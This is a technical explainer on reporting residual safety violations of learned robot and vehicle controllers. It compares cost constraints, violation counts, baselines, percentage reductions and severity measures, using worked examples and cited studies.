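# Reporting the safety violations that remain in evaluations of learned controllers

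## What counts as a violation and how results are usually stated

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, trained to choose the actions of a physical or simulated system. It can learn from data, such as recorded demonstrations (imitation learning), or by trial and error against a numerical score (reinforcement learning). Engineers have applied such controllers to robot arms, drones, cars, heating systems and insulin pumps. Reports on their safety often give a comparison with another system, such as 60% fewer collisions, which does not show how many collisions remain. To work that out, a reader needs to know what the developers counted as a violation, over how much operation they counted, and which system they compared with.

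For example, He and Deng (2026) trained a network in simulation to control a robot arm that pushes a peg into a hole, in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*. The hole leans by about 17 degrees and the peg must go in 30 mm. The force along the axis of the hole must stay under a ceiling that the user sets, between 6.5 and 9 newtons in training (9 newtons is roughly the weight of 0.9 kg). Such ceilings matter because too much force, in a short impact or a sustained push, can damage the part or the tool or injure a person working beside the robot, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*.

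Sixty times a second, the network receives 35 numbers, including the position of the peg relative to the hole, the contact force and the ceiling. It returns eight numbers. Six shift and turn the hand slightly, one sets the gain (how strongly the arm corrects an error in position), and one sets the insertion speed.

### Policy, episode, reward and cost

The policy is the rule that turns the 35 numbers into the eight. An episode is one attempt at insertion, and it ends with success, with failure or after 25 seconds. The training program computes a reward at every step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the average return, which is the total reward over an episode. He and Deng's reward rises as the peg nears its final position, and a penalty reduces it once the force passes 80% of the ceiling.

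When safety is part of the reward, the designer has to guess how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty that is too small produces an unsafe policy, while one that is too severe may stop the network from learning anything. They recommend a separate signal, the cost, which is a number assigned to unsafe behaviour at each step. In Safety Gym, the set of test tasks they released, the cost is 1 at an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

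The standard mathematical form for a problem with both signals is the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return, J_C is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses.

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a cost limit of d = 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, so it satisfies the constraint, although one episode in ten costs four times the limit. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96 episodes and zero in the other four also passes, with an average of 24.96, although 96% of its episodes exceed the limit. A policy with exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode passes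 too, although it never completes an episode safely.

Trained policies show the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming tested Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm for this problem, on a task in which a small simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazard zones. Its average cost was 19, under the limit of 25, but the 10% of episodes with the highest costs averaged 139. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that, for a plant with a maximum temperature, the constraint limits the average cost over many episodes but does not prohibit individual overshoots.

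A cost limit of this kind is a budget that allows the policy some cost, while a hard limit allows none. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) writes a hard limit as a condition on the cost at every time step. It adds that such conditions are much harder for learning algorithms to meet, so engineers often enforce them with a separate filter on the controller's actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the budget as a hard limit when d equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Because costs are never negative, an average of zero means that no episode can have a positive cost.

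A limit on probability falls between the two. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require that the system stay in its safe region for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that a well-chosen cost constraint can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it. If each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0, any episode with a violation costs at least 1, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the average cost. A limit of d = 0.05 therefore keeps unsafe episodes to 5% or fewer, whereas a limit of 25 does not bound their share. Conversely, a policy that is unsafe in only 1% of episodes, but for 1,000 steps each time, has an average cost of 10, far above the limit of 0.05.

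### Unsafe steps, violation events and unsafe episodes

Suppose the ceiling is 7.5 N and the force over ten steps of one insertion runs as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | 5.1 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Over 7.5 N | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

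An unsafe step is a single time step at which the system breaks the limit. The three unsafe steps in this trace are steps 3, 4 and 7. A violation event is an unbroken run of unsafe steps, so steps 3 and 4 form one event and step 7 forms another. An unsafe episode is one that contains at least one unsafe step, so the whole trace counts as one unsafe episode.

The three counts can move in different directions. If the force at steps 5 and 6 had been 7.6 N, the trace would have five unsafe steps instead of three, but only one event instead of two. The number of unsafe episodes would stay the same. A developer would therefore report a better result when counting events but a worse one when counting steps.

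Some researchers also leave out short violations. He and Deng apply a strict rule, under which an insertion passes only if the force stays within the ceiling at every step of the physics simulation, which runs at 120 steps per second. *Contact Harness* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, instead uses the "sustained peak" force, meaning the largest force that lasts for at least 0.2 seconds, or 24 steps in a row at that rate. Neither event in the table would count under this measure. The longer window may be reasonable for a part that bends slowly under load, but it leaves out the violations that matter for a part that cracks on impact.

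All of these counts depend on the limit, which research groups choose in different ways. Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, set a limit of 3 N for a robot finger that picks up a card. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) counts a peg as broken above 10 N in simulation and above 20 N on the physical robot. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) bases its threshold on the peak forces in 50 expert demonstrations of a task. The researchers added 10 N to the 99th percentile of those peaks and set a minimum threshold of 50 N. Such a threshold reflects how hard the experts pressed, which may differ greatly from the force the object can withstand.

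Moving the limit can change the result completely. In one series of He and Deng's trials, the trained policies never completed the insertion within the force ceiling when it was 5.5 N, although most of those attempts still got the peg in. They completed it within the ceiling in 36.9% of attempts at 6.5 N and in more than 98% above 9 N. Part of such a rise does not require a change in behaviour. He and Deng observe that a policy given no information about the ceiling can also score better under a looser one, because the same motion is more likely to stay within it.

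### Violations during training and violations of the finished policy

A controller can break its limits while it is still learning or after training has ended. Zhang and colleagues call the first problem safe exploration and the second safe execution. In simulation, a violation during training harms nobody, and He and Deng's percentages describe frozen policies run on new episodes. On a physical robot, violations during training are real, so Ray and colleagues measure both the total cost per episode of the final policy and the average cost per step over all of training.

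An average over training can hide violations, because episodes under the limit cancel those over it. Suppose that a policy's expected cost alternates between 5 and 45 from one episode to the next as it learns, and that d = 25. The shortfalls of 20 cancel the excesses of 20, so the average violation is zero even though every second episode runs a policy far over the limit. Theorists separate a measure that allows this cancelling from a stricter one that adds up only the excesses. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the stricter total is never smaller than the other, so a good result on the cancelling measure does not guarantee a good one on the strict measure. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) illustrates the need for the stricter measure with driving, where being extra careful in other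 episodes cannot make up for a crash. In the simulations of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), a standard algorithm kept violating its constraints throughout training, while its error averaged over episodes shrank.

Many practical algorithms are Lagrangian, meaning they penalize cost and increase the penalty weight whenever the cost is over the limit. Bista warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the policy may break the constraint while the weight is still adjusting. Mestres and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for their own method. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy in a training run of fixed length stays within a margin of the limit. The margin depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates costs from its trials. The researchers acknowledge that the version they ran for a humanoid robot and a small drone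 does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

### Exposure and baseline

Exposure is the amount of operation, or the number of risky situations, over which evaluators count violations. It may be measured in hours, miles, episodes or encounters with an obstacle. Dividing violations by exposure gives a rate, so the choice of exposure measure affects comparisons even when the counts are undisputed.

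He and Deng's main experiment gave each method 5,760 attempts to insert a peg. Their learned controller succeeded on 96.5% of attempts, and on 85.8% it succeeded without ever exceeding the force limit. It therefore inserted the peg but broke the limit on almost 11% of attempts, or about 620. A fixed-gain controller scored 69.7% and 50.1%, so it did the same on almost 20% of attempts. Per attempt, the learned controller had about 45% fewer of these violations. Because it also completed more insertions, the reduction per completed insertion is larger, at about 60% (from 28% to 11%). Both reductions are correct, but neither covers failed attempts, some of which may also have exceeded the limit.

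The baseline is the system or requirement that developers compare their controller against, here the fixed-gain controller. The developers could instead have chosen another network in the experiment, which received the permitted range of gains but no information about the force ceiling, and which completed 89.3% of attempts within the ceiling. 85.8% is no improvement on that, though He and Deng found no statistically significant difference between the learned controllers in the harder conditions where they tested for one. Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers, which is called the human baseline.

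### Three ways of stating a result

A percentage reduction is one minus the ratio of the controller's violation rate to the baseline's, so it doesn't show how many violations remain. The 45% reduction in the peg trials is compatible with the controller exceeding the ceiling in about one attempt in nine, but it would also be compatible with one in nine thousand.

The phrase "constraint satisfied" normally means that the average cost was at or below d. Readers still need to check how the cost was spread over episodes and whether d was acceptable. Tetteh and Fleming's tasks allow up to 1,000 steps per episode and set d at 25. On a task where each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a controller could be unsafe in 2.5% of the steps of every full-length episode and still satisfy the constraint.

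The meaning of "zero violations" depends on how a violation is defined, how much exposure the controller had, and whether the zero was proved or observed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims about robots into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. The peg experiment has one zero that is a formal guarantee and one that is empirical. The gain is guaranteed to stay within its permitted range because software clips every request into that range before the arm acts on it. The zero for force was observed in trials with friction lower than any in training, where the learned controller completed all 1,440 attempts without exceeding the force ceiling. When friction was higher than any in training, the same policies completed the task without exceeding the ceiling in 15% of attempts.

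## What a percentage reduction says and hides

Call the baseline's violation rate r_b and the learned controller's rate r_c, and suppose that both cover the same kind of exposure. Developers can compare the two by division or by subtraction:

$$R = 1 - \frac{r_c}{r_b} \qquad\qquad A = r_b - r_c$$

R is the relative reduction, a share of the baseline's rate, and A is the absolute reduction, in the same unit as the rates. If violations fall from 4% of episodes to 2%, R is 50% and A is two percentage points. Epidemiologists call r_c/r_b the risk ratio, and aviation engineers also use this term for collision-avoidance systems.

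A equals R times r_b, so a reader needs the baseline's rate to work out either figure from the other. *Ten simple rules for interpreting and evaluating a meta-analysis* gives the example of a treatment that multiplies a risk by 0.75, lowering it from 50% to 37.5% in one group of patients and from 5% to 3.75% in another. R is 25% in both groups, but A is 12.5 points in the first and 1.25 in the second. The same A can also correspond to different values of R. An absolute reduction of one point removes every violation if the baseline's rate is 1%, but only one in fifty if it is 50%.

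A relative reduction R, such as the 45% in the peg trials, does not by itself determine the residual violation rate, r_c. Given the absolute reduction A as well, a reader can divide A by R to get the baseline's rate, then subtract A to get r_c. For example, if a 50% relative reduction is also a reduction of two percentage points, the baseline's violation rate is 4% and the controller's is 2%.

### One controller against four baselines

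Suppose a learned controller breaks its limit in 20 of 1,000 test episodes, and four other systems run the same episodes (all numbers in this example are invented).

| Baseline | Episodes with a violation, out of 1,000 | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 800 | 97.5% | 78 |
| Policy trained without a safety constraint | 200 | 90% | 18 |
| Tuned policy from an existing constrained method | 40 | 50% | 2 |
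| Rule-based controller already in use | 16 | −25% (an increase) | −0.4 |

The learned controller behaves identically in all four rows. If an operator runs it for 10,000 episodes a day under the same conditions, about 200 will contain a violation, whichever row the developer publishes. With the rule-based controller, about 160 would. An operator who replaces the rule-based controller because of the 97.5% reduction therefore gets about 40 more unsafe episodes a day.

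Absolute reductions have the same problem, because they are also largest against the weakest baseline. Only the residual rate, 2% of episodes, is the same in every comparison.

### Which question each baseline answers

A random policy picks its actions without regard to the situation. A lower violation rate than a random policy's shows that the controller learned something relevant to the limit, but this is a weak standard on most tasks. The comparison can also mislead, because random pushes may cancel out and leave a robot trembling near its starting point, where it seldom reaches a hazard.

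To find out whether safety training has any effect, researchers compare the controller with a policy that learned the same task from reward alone. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds its benchmark of simulated robots around this comparison, dividing each algorithm's cost by that of TRPO, a standard algorithm that maximizes reward and ignores cost. In one task, a three-jointed arm reaches for goals among eight hazard zones. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to TRPO cut the arm's cost by 91%, from 23.9 to 2.1 per episode. The penalty clearly worked, but the arm still exceeded the cost limit, which was zero. Zhao and colleagues found that the constrained algorithms generally had difficulty reaching zero violations.

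"Unconstrained" can also describe quite different policies. *BAP-SRL* (2026) presents a driving policy for a simulated junction, where a cyclist may run a red light while one car follows a metre behind and another drives alongside. The policy collided in 9% of test episodes. Two unconstrained algorithms collided in 30.5% and 44%, so the reduction is either 70% or 80%, depending on which one is the baseline. The reward function already penalizes collisions, so even the unconstrained policies had some safety training.

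A developer who claims a better method needs a harder comparison, against tuned policies from existing constrained methods. The reduction at the junction is smaller in this comparison. *BAP-SRL* reports a reduction of 74% against Constrained Policy Optimization, which collided in 34.3% of episodes, and 61% against a standard Lagrangian algorithm, which collided in 23%. Against the strongest alternative in the same results, which collided in 16.5%, the reduction is 45%. Another constrained alternative collided in 46% of episodes, more often than either unconstrained policy, so including a constraint in training does not by itself make a baseline strong.

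The baseline's settings matter as much as its algorithm. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained a simulated race car with a Lagrangian algorithm plus scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well an image fits a description. They called an episode a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit. Their policies had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 18.3% for the same Lagrangian algorithm without CLIP, a reduction of 56%. But that baseline used a different number of training updates and a different starting weight for the penalty. A version with closely matched settings had catastrophes in only 2.5% of episodes, less than a third of the new method's rate. Since the matched version came from just two training runs, Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety.

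An operator deciding whether to replace a controller needs to know the violation rate of the one already installed. Research papers often compare a learned controller with a hand-written stand-in instead, which may be much weaker than a controller that engineers have refined over years of service. *Geometric Distributional Control* (2026) compares a learned driving controller with a rule-based safety controller, with the "weak" controller that produced its training data, and with several learned policies. On one set of simulated routes, the average violation of the known constraints was 0.133 for the rule-based controller and 0.014 for the weak one. The learned controller scored zero, which is a 100% reduction against both, even though the rule-based controller's average violation was more than nine times the weak one's. None of the systems had a collision, so the percentage reduction in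 collisions is undefined.

Human baselines help in deciding whether a machine or a person should do a task, but the comparison depends on which people do the task and under what conditions. A self-driving car that crashes less often than the average driver may still crash more often than a sober, experienced one.

None of these comparisons settles whether 20 violations in 1,000 episodes is acceptable. That takes a fixed requirement, preferably written down before the test. If the requirement is at most one violation in 1,000 episodes, the invented controller has 20 times as many as allowed, despite its 97.5% reduction. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that the requirement should be zero wherever a violation means catastrophe. They accept positive cost limits for things like battery use or wear. For collisions, they object that a limit such as the customary 25 confuses what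 the system must achieve with a setting that researchers adjust to make training work. If the requirement is zero, the controller can only pass or fail, because calculating a percentage relative to the requirement would mean dividing by zero.

Comparing a controller with one that does nothing helps to show whether a low violation rate comes from skill or from inactivity, since a parked car also has few collisions. In the race-car experiments, Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 evaluation episodes, and no policy completed the first of the route's seven stages. Across six groups of policies, average cost correlated almost perfectly with distance travelled (0.98), and they concluded that lower cost largely reflected less movement. The robot arm with the 91% cut in cost also received 70% less reward than its unconstrained counterpart. Doing nothing is not safe for every system, since a drone with its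 motors off falls. Where it is safe, a developer should report how much of the task the controller completed alongside its violation rate.

### Small baselines and averages over tasks

A relative reduction cannot exceed 100%, because a violation rate cannot fall below zero, but a relative increase has no such limit. Going from 40 violations to 20 is a 50% reduction, and going from 20 back to 40 is a 100% increase.

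Two results in *GUARD* show how much this can distort a comparison. Both come from the Defense task, in which a robot keeps moving targets out of a protected circle while avoiding hazards. For a swimming robot made of three links, the Lagrangian penalty cut the cost per episode from 44.6 to 0.25, or by 99%. For a drone, the cost rose from 0.08 to 0.23, or by 195%. The drone finished with a slightly lower cost than the swimmer, even though its percentage change looks far worse.

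The drone's percentage is so large because its baseline was already close to zero. When the baseline has so few violations, a single event can change the result. If a baseline has two violations in 1,000 episodes and a controller has one, the reduction is 50%. One more violation by the controller would make it 0%, and one more by the baseline instead would make it 67%. If the baseline had 200 violations and the controller 20, one more by the baseline would only move the reduction from 90% to 90.05%. The sensitivity at low counts comes from the arithmetic and adds to the sampling error in any count of rare events.

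The percentage also depends on whether the developer counts failures or successes. In the invented example, the tuned constrained policy has 40 unsafe episodes and the learned controller has 20, a drop of 50%. The number of safe episodes rises from 960 to 980, an increase of 2%. The absolute difference is two percentage points either way. The Canadian biostatistician Mindel Sheps raised this problem for medical trials in 1958. She recommended counting the bad outcomes when a treatment lowers the risk and the good outcomes when it raises the risk. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) develops her answer. Under her rule, the drone's tripled cost would not appear as an increase of 195%, but the rule applies only to outcomes that either happen or do not, which excludes an average cost.

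Averaging percentages over several tasks makes matters worse. For the nine robots in the Defense task, the Lagrangian penalty produced these costs per episode:

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 37.5 | 1.18 | 97% |
| Swimmer | 44.6 | 0.25 | 99% |
| Ant | 46.2 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Walker | 52.2 | 0.81 | 98% |
| Humanoid | 4.3 | 3.02 | 30% |
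| Hopper | 26.9 | 1.20 | 96% |
| Three-jointed arm | 22.1 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Six-jointed arm | 56.5 | 1.01 | 98% |
| Drone | 0.08 | 0.23 | −195% |

The mean of the nine percentages is 57%, although no robot had a reduction close to that. Without the drone, the mean is 89%. Adding up the costs before dividing gives a reduction of 96.5%, because the robots with the highest baseline costs dominate the sum and the drone barely affects it. A geometric mean of the nine ratios, which gives a halving and a doubling equal weight, gives a reduction of 94%, but it fails if any cost is exactly zero. Each cost is an average over only two training runs, so the drone's increase may be due to chance, yet it lowers the mean by more than 30 points.

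Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, but that this does not hold for ratios. Headline results in robotics are nevertheless often average percentages. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which presents a way to train robot models that act on images and verbal instructions, reports a safety cost 57% lower on average across five benchmarks than that of an earlier method, SafeVLA. Cuts of 90% on four benchmarks and an increase of 75% on the fifth would give the same average. A table of both systems' costs on each benchmark shows whether the cost rose on any of them, and takes little more space than the headline.

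### When a percentage carries over to other conditions

One advantage of relative figures is that they may carry over from deliberately dangerous tests to ordinary conditions better than absolute rates do. The junction test in *BAP-SRL* brings the cyclist, the tailgater and the car alongside together in a single crossing, so the 9% collision rate doesn't estimate how often the policy would crash at an ordinary junction. But if the new policy avoids the same share of an older policy's collisions in both settings, a developer could estimate its collision rate on ordinary roads by measuring the older policy's rate there and multiplying by the ratio of their test rates.

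Doctors routinely combine a patient's own baseline risk with the relative risk from trials. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), two standard guides to medical evidence, the *Cochrane Handbook* and the GRADE guidelines, recommend this. Colnet and colleagues illustrate why it can work with data on drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients who started with a risk of about 20% and in patients who started at 1.5%. The absolute reductions were 8 points and 0.6 points, so doctors had to treat 13 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, and 167 in the second. The absolute reduction in one group would therefore not have predicted the reduction in the other.

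*A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* offers broader support for the practice, noting that relative measures are on average more consistent across medical studies than absolute ones. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) tested two ways of applying results from a screening trial to a wider population. Carrying over the whole pattern of deaths, adjusted for patients' characteristics, underestimated six-year mortality by about 7%. Carrying over only the risk ratio tied the estimates to the population's own baseline risk. The second approach therefore needs data on that baseline risk, or at least a reasonable model of it, and a developer who publishes only a percentage supplies neither.

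A ratio can also isolate what a method contributes, provided everything else stays the same. Zhao and colleagues gave every algorithm in *GUARD* the same underlying learner and network size, so that differences in cost come from the safety component. In a similar check, *BAP-SRL* removed the part of its method that gives the cyclist priority over the cars, and the collision rate doubled from 9% to 18%. Subtracting the rates would isolate the component's effect just as well, but the ratio is more likely to hold at an easier or harder junction.

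Whether it does hold depends on how the controller prevents violations. Huitfeldt and colleagues work out the conditions for medical treatments, and they apply equally to, say, a filter that overrides a robot's dangerous actions. Suppose that the filter works in a share q of episodes, perhaps those in which its camera has a clear view. If it only ever prevents violations, and if a clear view is as common in dangerous episodes as in harmless ones, then

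$$r_c = r_b\,(1-q) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad R = q$$

R then does not depend on the baseline's rate, so the same percentage will apply in a new setting if the camera has a clear view equally often there. All three conditions can fail, since the filter may cause some violations of its own, the view may be worst where the danger is greatest, and the new setting may have more fog.

Even a little harm from the filter is enough to spoil the result when violations are rare. If it causes a violation in a share h of the episodes that would otherwise have been safe, the rate becomes

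$$r_c = r_b\,(1-q) + (1-r_b)\,h$$

If q = 90% and h = 0.1% (invented values), the filter lowers a baseline violation rate of 20% to 2.08%, a 90% reduction, but raises a baseline rate of 0.1% to 0.11%, a 10% increase. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* warns of the same effect in medicine, where a treatment with a small risk of its own may help high-risk patients but not low-risk ones. Developers tend to test controllers where violations are common, because rare violations take so long to observe. They then deploy the controllers where violations are rare, so the percentage reduction is more likely to shrink than grow in deployment.

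A complete learned policy is less likely than a filter to meet the first condition, since it replaces all of the old behaviour, including the parts that were safe. At the simulated junction, the unconstrained TRPO policy hit the cyclist in 22.5% of episodes and the new policy in 2%. But TRPO never had a collision with the car behind, while the new policy had one in 3% of episodes. That difference rests on only a few collisions, but if it is real, the overall reduction would be smaller on a road with many tailgaters and few cyclists, and the new policy could even have more collisions than TRPO.

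Medical researchers disagree about how far to trust a constant ratio even for drugs. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, point out that the assumption rests on custom and observation, not theory. They propose a curved relationship in which patients at moderate risk benefit most. *Relative risk reduction*, a critique of how vaccine trials report their results, relays the objection that consistency across studies does not by itself make a measure meaningful. This is a fair criticism of publishing the ratio alone, but a weaker one of using the ratio to predict a rate, because the prediction depends on consistency, which researchers can test.

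The tests so far suggest that a learned controller's percentage reduction in one setting is a poor guide to its reduction in another. In *GUARD*'s goal-reaching task with eight hazard zones, adding the same Lagrangian penalty to the same algorithm cut the cost by 91% for the three-jointed arm but by only 7% for the humanoid. Tetteh and Fleming tested their CLIP method in a driving simulator with three settings, from light traffic on a small map to dense traffic on a large one. In the hardest setting, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a relative reduction of 39%. In the middle setting, the share was 28.0% against 26.0%, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. In the easiest setting, the share rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, though with only three training runs per method. A developer who applied the hardest setting's 39% reduction to the easiest would have predicted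 catastrophes in about 9% of episodes.

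## Measuring severity, duration and the worst cases

Most of the rates compared so far count a violation once, however large or long it is. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for robot models, points out that under a force ceiling of 200 N, a peak of 201 N and a peak of 500 N each add one to the count. Other measures reflect how far and for how long a controller exceeded the limit, and how bad its worst episodes were. Switching measures can reverse a comparison.

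Suppose controllers P and Q each run 100 episodes of 100 steps under the same limit (all numbers are invented). P exceeds the limit by 1 unit for one step in each of 20 episodes. Q exceeds it by 10 units for 10 consecutive steps in each of 2 episodes. Both stay within the limit at all other times.

| Measure | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 20% | 2% | Q |
| Share of unsafe steps | 0.2% | 0.2% | tie |
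| Violation events per opportunity (500 opportunities each) | 4% | 0.4% | Q |
| Longest unbroken violation | 1 step | 10 steps | P |
| Maximum exceedance | 1 unit | 10 units | P |
| Summed exceedance | 20 unit-steps | 200 unit-steps | P |
| Worst window of 10 steps | 10% unsafe | 100% unsafe | P |
| Value at risk of summed exceedance, 5% level | 1 | 0 | Q |
| CVaR of summed exceedance, worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 40 | P |

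All of these measures start from the exceedance, which is how far the measured quantity x goes past its limit L. For step t of episode i,

$$e_{i,t} = \max(0,\; x_{i,t} - L) \qquad\qquad u_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_{i,t} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so u marks the unsafe steps. N is the number of episodes and T_i is the number of steps in episode i.

### Counting episodes, steps and events

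$$\text{unsafe-episode rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_t u_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \text{share of unsafe steps} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t u_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}$$

The unsafe-episode rate favours Q by a factor of ten. It doesn't measure the depth of a violation, and *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) notes that it counts a single brief lapse the same as a sustained or repeated violation. The rate also depends on episode length. If the same operation were cut into 50 episodes of 200 steps, P's rate could rise from 20% to 40% with no change in its behaviour.

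The share of unsafe steps reflects duration, so P and Q tie at 20 steps out of 10,000. It does not measure depth or distinguish 20 separate lapses from two long ones. Adding harmless time also lowers the share. Another 100 steps of standing still at the end of each episode would halve it for both P and Q. Averaging the share over episodes can give a very different figure from pooling all the steps. If a 10-step episode has five unsafe steps and a 990-step episode has none, the average of the two shares is 25%, but the pooled share is 0.5%.

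The name of a rate does not reliably show how a paper calculates it. *SafeMind* (2026), which presents a controller for four-legged robots, defines its "safety violation rate" as a share of time steps, while Huang and colleagues use the same name for a share of episodes. P's rate would be 0.2% under *SafeMind*'s definition and 20% under theirs.

The rate of violation events per opportunity is V/M, where V is the number of violation events and M is the number of situations in which a violation could have occurred. Huang and colleagues count an opportunity whenever a safety rule comes into play, such as when a robot starts to grasp something. Suppose the limit for P and Q matters only when the robot passes an obstacle, and each controller does so 500 times. P's rate is then 4% and Q's is 0.4%. But if Q stalled in most episodes and made only 20 passes, its rate would be 10%, more than twice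 P's, while its unsafe-episode rate would still be 2%.

This rate still doesn't show how deep each violation was or how long it lasted, and it can be calculated from very few opportunities. Huang and colleagues therefore also publish the raw totals and the share of a task's safety rules that the robot triggered at least once. In their own tests, though, the rates per episode and per opportunity ranked the policies in the same order.

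### Length, depth and their sum

The longest unbroken violation is the largest number of unsafe steps in a row:

$$D = \max\{\,k : u_{i,t} = u_{i,t+1} = \dots = u_{i,t+k-1} = 1 \text{ for some } i, t\,\}$$

The length of the longest violation matters when a system, such as a motor that can overheat, tolerates a short overshoot but not a long one. This measure does not include how far the system exceeds the limit or how many other violations occur. It is also sensitive to noise, because a single reading within the limit halfway through each of Q's violations would cut the longest from ten steps to five.

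Maximum exceedance and summed exceedance are

$$E_{\max} = \max_{i,t}\, e_{i,t} \qquad\qquad S = \sum_i \sum_t e_{i,t}\,\Delta t$$

where Δt is the length of a step. Maximum exceedance leaves out duration and frequency, so a controller that goes 10 units over once scores the same as one that does so in every episode. One faulty sensor reading can determine it. It can also only rise as a test goes on, which puts the controller with the longer test at a disadvantage.

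Summed exceedance combines depth and duration, and is measured in units such as newton-seconds or, for room temperature, degree-hours. P's total is 20 unit-steps and Q's is 200. The total doesn't show how the exceedance was distributed, so 200 separate one-step lapses of one unit each would match Q's score. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for a worker's exposure to noise, but it would be badly wrong for a part that cracks 5 units above the limit, because Q would break the part and the 200 small lapses would not.

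A rolling window picks out bursts of violations. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, takes the highest share of unsafe steps in any stretch of W consecutive steps:

$$\max_t\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t} u_k$$

The result depends heavily on the window length W. Within a single episode, the worst 10-step window is 10% unsafe for P and 100% for Q. With a 100-step window, the figures are 1% and 10%. If the window covers the whole test, both are 0.2%, which is the overall share of unsafe steps. The measure leaves out the depth of violations and everything that happens outside the worst window.

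Tomashevskiy used 1,000-step windows to evaluate a simulated car that learns to merge while traffic keeps changing. Soon after a change in traffic, a version with two safety mechanisms had violations in 4.4% of steps, compared with 5.1% for a version that only filtered out dangerous actions. In the worst window, however, the version with two mechanisms had the higher rate, at about 5.4% compared with 3.4%. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the reversal could be due to chance.

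### Severity weights as exchange rates

A severity weight is a function that converts the exceedance at each step into a score before the evaluator adds up the scores. It determines how many small violations count as much as one large one. Summed exceedance uses a linear weight, under which one step at 10 units counts as much as ten steps at 1 unit. A quadratic weight squares the exceedance, so one step at 10 units counts as much as a hundred at 1 unit.

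Q has two violations and P has 20, so P is preferable only if one of Q's violations is more than ten times as bad as one of P's. The last column of the next table shows the rate that each weight implies.

| Weight | P | Q | One Q violation equals this many P violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unsafe step counts 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Linear | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Quadratic | 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear, clipped at 5 units | 20 | 100 | 50 |
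| Deepest step of each episode only, clipped at 5 units | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected injuries, sturdy person | 0 | 1 | no finite number |
| Expected injuries, frail person | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A clipped weight stops rising once a violation reaches a certain depth. This makes sense when the damage is already complete at that depth, as with a crushed part. *SafeVLA-Bench* computes its severity index by clipping each depth to a scale from 0 to 1 and keeping only the worst one in each trial. Together, these choices make Q look twice as good as P, because clipping discards half the depth of Q's violations and keeping only the deepest step discards their length.

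An injury-based weight replaces the exceedance with an estimated chance of injury. In the table, a violation by Q has a 50% chance of injuring the person, whether sturdy or frail. A violation by P never injures the sturdy person but has a 10% chance of injuring the frail one. P is safer around the sturdy person and Q is safer around the frail one, although neither controller has changed. A chance of injury is easier to interpret than a squared newton, but the ranking depends on how accurate the injury estimates are.

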